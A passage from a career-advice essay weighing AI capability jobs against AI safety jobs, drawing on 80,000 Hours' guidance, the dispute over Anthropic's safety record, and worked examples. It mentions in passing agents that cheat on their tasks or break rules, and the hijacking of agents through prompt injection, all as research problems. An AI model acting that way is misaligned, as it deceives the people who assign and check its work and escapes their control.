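Capability research seems to have fewer fellowships for outsiders, since developers recruit directly from universities and from each other. There are therefore no similar figures to compare with the acceptance rates for safety fellowships, so those rates don't show that safety is the harder field to enter.

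### Taking a capability job first

Some people who want to work on safety consider spending a few years on capability research first, to learn from the best engineers and make contacts. 80,000 Hours asked experts whether people worried about AI should be open to these jobs, and an episode of its podcast 80k After Hours presents 11 anonymous answers.

One expert whom 80,000 Hours quotes at length argued that one extra person hardly matters to capability research. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more would add only 1 in 6,000. The expert thought what the person learned would matter much more to safety.

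If all 6,000 authors contribute equally, each brings progress forward by about an hour and a half a year. But most of those authors weren't building frontier models. If 500 people are responsible for most of the progress, each brings it forward by about 17.5 hours a year, which still isn't much. The expert also assumed that faster progress now does little harm to safety, which is harder to defend since Christiano's overhang argument has weakened.

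80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify almost anything, though it doesn't say the argument is always wrong. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI, and it recommends trying hard to build the same skills elsewhere. It also warns about "golden handcuffs", pay so high that people stay longer than they think they should. Colleagues can also change a person's views, sometimes without good arguments.

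The value of starting in capability research and moving to safety later depends heavily on whether the person makes the move. Suppose someone could spend ten years on safety, or two years on capability followed by eight on safety. If the capability job makes them 30% more productive for those eight years, the second path is worth 10.4 ordinary years of safety work (8 × 1.3), slightly more than the first. With a 20% chance that they never move, the expected value drops to 8.3 years, and the capability job would need to make them 56% more productive to break even (10 ÷ (8 × 0.8) ≈ 1.56).

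This leaves out any harm from the two years of capability work, and any good the person does for safety if they stay. It also treats all years as equally important. Someone who expects the next two years to matter most would have a stronger reason to start on safety now. Doing the capability job first might make sense for a person who wants to study how large-scale training makes agents reckless, because very few places outside the big companies can teach that.

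Part of the advice from 80,000 Hours is out of date. In 2024, the organisation thought that scaling up models sped up progress the most, and that fine-tuning and other work after the main training sped it up less. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning for their most advanced agents, so a job training agents looks much more central to capability research than it did then.

### Safety work at a company that builds frontier agents

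A safety researcher can also join a frontier developer. 80,000 Hours thinks some of these jobs are among the best ways to reduce the risks, because people inside have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues. It highlights alignment, interpretability, threat modelling and information security. It recommends avoiding most other jobs at these companies, including sales and operations, unless the applicant greatly trusts the leadership.

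Anthropic is the hardest case because many people joined it for its reputation for safety. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares started trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself and still races to build it first. They also accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

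Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center for AI Safety also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills, and of weakening its own safety policy in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. There were more than 1,000 signatories by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the center's newsletter. They included people who want to build AI as fast as possible and people who want to stop, but many are mathematicians, lawyers or writers with no inside knowledge of how Anthropic treats its safety teams.

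An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the company wants "a race to the top on safety", in which it shows that careful development can succeed commercially and other companies have to compete on safety too. Dario Amodei had defended the same strategy in October, in a reply to an earlier critic that *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. He argued that it works far better when the company pursuing it is at the frontier, and he listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the February changes as necessary for flexibility.

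There is some evidence for a race to the top. 80,000 Hours noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a year of Anthropic's first one in 2023, apparently under its influence. But the February changes are to that same policy, and competitors may also copy Anthropic when it drops commitments.

Someone considering a job at Anthropic needs to judge the role as well as the company. 80,000 Hours argues that people can do work that reduces risk even if their employer is increasing danger overall. On that view, an engineer could fully agree with the statement and still take a job stopping attackers from hijacking Claude. An applicant who finds Amodei persuasive could also turn down a job there that has little to do with safety.

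However, this leaves out the signatories' concern that safety researchers help a company grow simply by being there, if its reputation for safety attracts investors and staff. One more researcher probably makes little difference to that reputation at a company with over 5,000 employees, unless the researcher is famous.

80,000 Hours discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. Even so, it advises applicants to judge a company by actions that require real sacrifice rather than by what managers say, and to stay ready to quit. It has also heard of companies suggesting that people who applied for jobs reducing catastrophic risk apply for other jobs instead.

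People have moved both into and out of AI companies. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic (Carlsmith, 2025). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, saying that both companies cared more about beating each other than about safety (Fortune, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

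Most safety researchers who join, stay at or leave these companies never explain their decision in public, so these few cases can't show how often researchers come to regret it.

Some later employers may also object to someone having worked at a frontier company. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators might worry about a person who still owns shares in a company they have to judge.

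### What one person adds

The value of taking a job depends partly on who would do it otherwise. 80,000 Hours doesn't think being replaceable excuses doing harmful work, since the person who gets the offer would probably do the job better than the runner-up. It also usually finds replaceability too hard to model, but a simple model can help an applicant identify what they need to find out.

Suppose an engineer has two offers. At a large developer, she would prevent 100 harmful incidents a year. At a small evaluator, she would prevent 60. Write *D* for the number that the developer's next-best applicant would prevent, and *E* for the evaluator's. Whichever job she turns down goes to the next-best applicant, so

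advantage of the developer = (100 − *D*) − (60 − *E*)

| Developer's next-best applicant prevents | Evaluator would hire nobody else | Evaluator's next-best prevents 30 | Evaluator's next-best prevents 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −10 | 20 | 40 |
| 80 | −40 | −10 | 10 |
| 90 | −50 | −20 | 0 |

If she looked only at her own results, she would always choose the developer. But if the developer's runner-up would prevent 80 incidents and the evaluator's would prevent 30, she adds 20 at the developer and 30 at the evaluator. She would add the same at both if the developer's runner-up would prevent 70 instead. The better choice therefore depends on the strength of the next-best applicant, which is what she knows least about.

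She can ask the hiring manager, who may be willing to say how close the second candidate was or what the team would do if she declined. An employer that has been searching for six months probably doesn't have a strong second choice. A well-known company that attracts hundreds of applicants for a job is more likely to have one, but it may also have enough money to hire both.

The model also leaves out what the runners-up do next. Suppose the developer's runner-up would find other safety work and prevent 15 more incidents there, while the evaluator's runner-up would leave the field. Taking the developer's job would then prevent 35 additional incidents (20 + 15), compared with 30 at the evaluator, which changes the answer again, to the developer's job.

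If a candidate thinks a job does harm overall, a weak runner-up gives her a reason to turn it down, because she would do the harmful work much better than the runner-up would. Someone who thinks faster progress on agents is good would see the weak runner-up as a reason to accept.

### Three people choosing

The first is a security engineer who has spent eight years protecting a bank's networks. She already has the experience that 80,000 Hours considers hard to acquire, and she can try agent security through a part-time fellowship without leaving the bank. The work would suit her if she likes searching for the one message that gets past an agent's defenses and can accept that nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection.

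A capability team might suit her better if she prefers building things to looking for ways to break them. Her experience could also be useful there, because the people who design an agent's tools and permissions make many of the decisions that matter for security. She should find out whether the team would let her make those decisions or only ask her to review them at the end. If she wants to train models to resist attacks, she'll need to learn more machine learning whichever job she takes.

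The second is a doctoral student who trains agents to complete long tasks. His papers will probably attract offers from capability teams first. Yong Zheng-Xin, a doctoral student at Brown University, describes a similar experience in *Surprising lessons from my research scientist job search* (Yong, 2026). In late 2025 Yong applied for jobs in safety and in multilingual models, but most of the resulting opportunities were in multilingual work and post-training (the training a model gets after it has learned from a large amount of text). Yong had done little research on core safety topics.

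Yong turned down the offers, took an Astra fellowship and put off graduating until 2027. Yong restarted the job search in mid-May and had attractive offers within a month. Only one or two papers really mattered in the search, which is encouraging for someone who would need only one good safety paper. But delaying graduation brought worries about funding, and this is one success story. People who took the same risk and didn't find a job are less likely to write about it.

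The student has good reason to accept a capability offer if he wants to learn large-scale training, needs a salary soon, or thinks better agents are worth building for their own sake. The reasons for a safety job are stronger if he suspects that his agents cheat on their tasks and wants to know why, or if few other applicants have trained an agent. He might not need long to prepare for safety work, since he can turn one chapter of his thesis into a study of how training agents to persist affects their rule-breaking.

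The third is a software tester at a company that makes accounting software. She is used to turning vague requirements into tests that pass or fail, and finding the strange inputs that make a program crash. Building benchmarks for agents takes both skills. She lacks experience with models that give a different answer each time and with people trying to defeat her tests.

ARENA expects applicants to know Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. Its curriculum is free online, so people can find out whether they like the work before they apply for anything. It would be unwise to quit a job in the hope of a fellowship. Someone who applied to five programmes, each with a 5% acceptance rate, would have about a 23% chance of at least one place if the decisions were independent (1 − 0.95⁵). The real chance is probably lower, because programmes tend to choose the same people.

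Testing for an evaluator would suit her if she cares most about rare, serious failures and is willing to study how attackers think. A product team that builds agents would suit her if she likes quick releases and seeing users benefit. That team may also be easier to join, because its tests are closer to the ones she writes now. She could also ask her current employer to let her test the agent it is adding to its accounting software. She would learn how agents fail before choosing between the two fields, and a test suite that catches an agent paying the wrong supplier would help her apply for either job.
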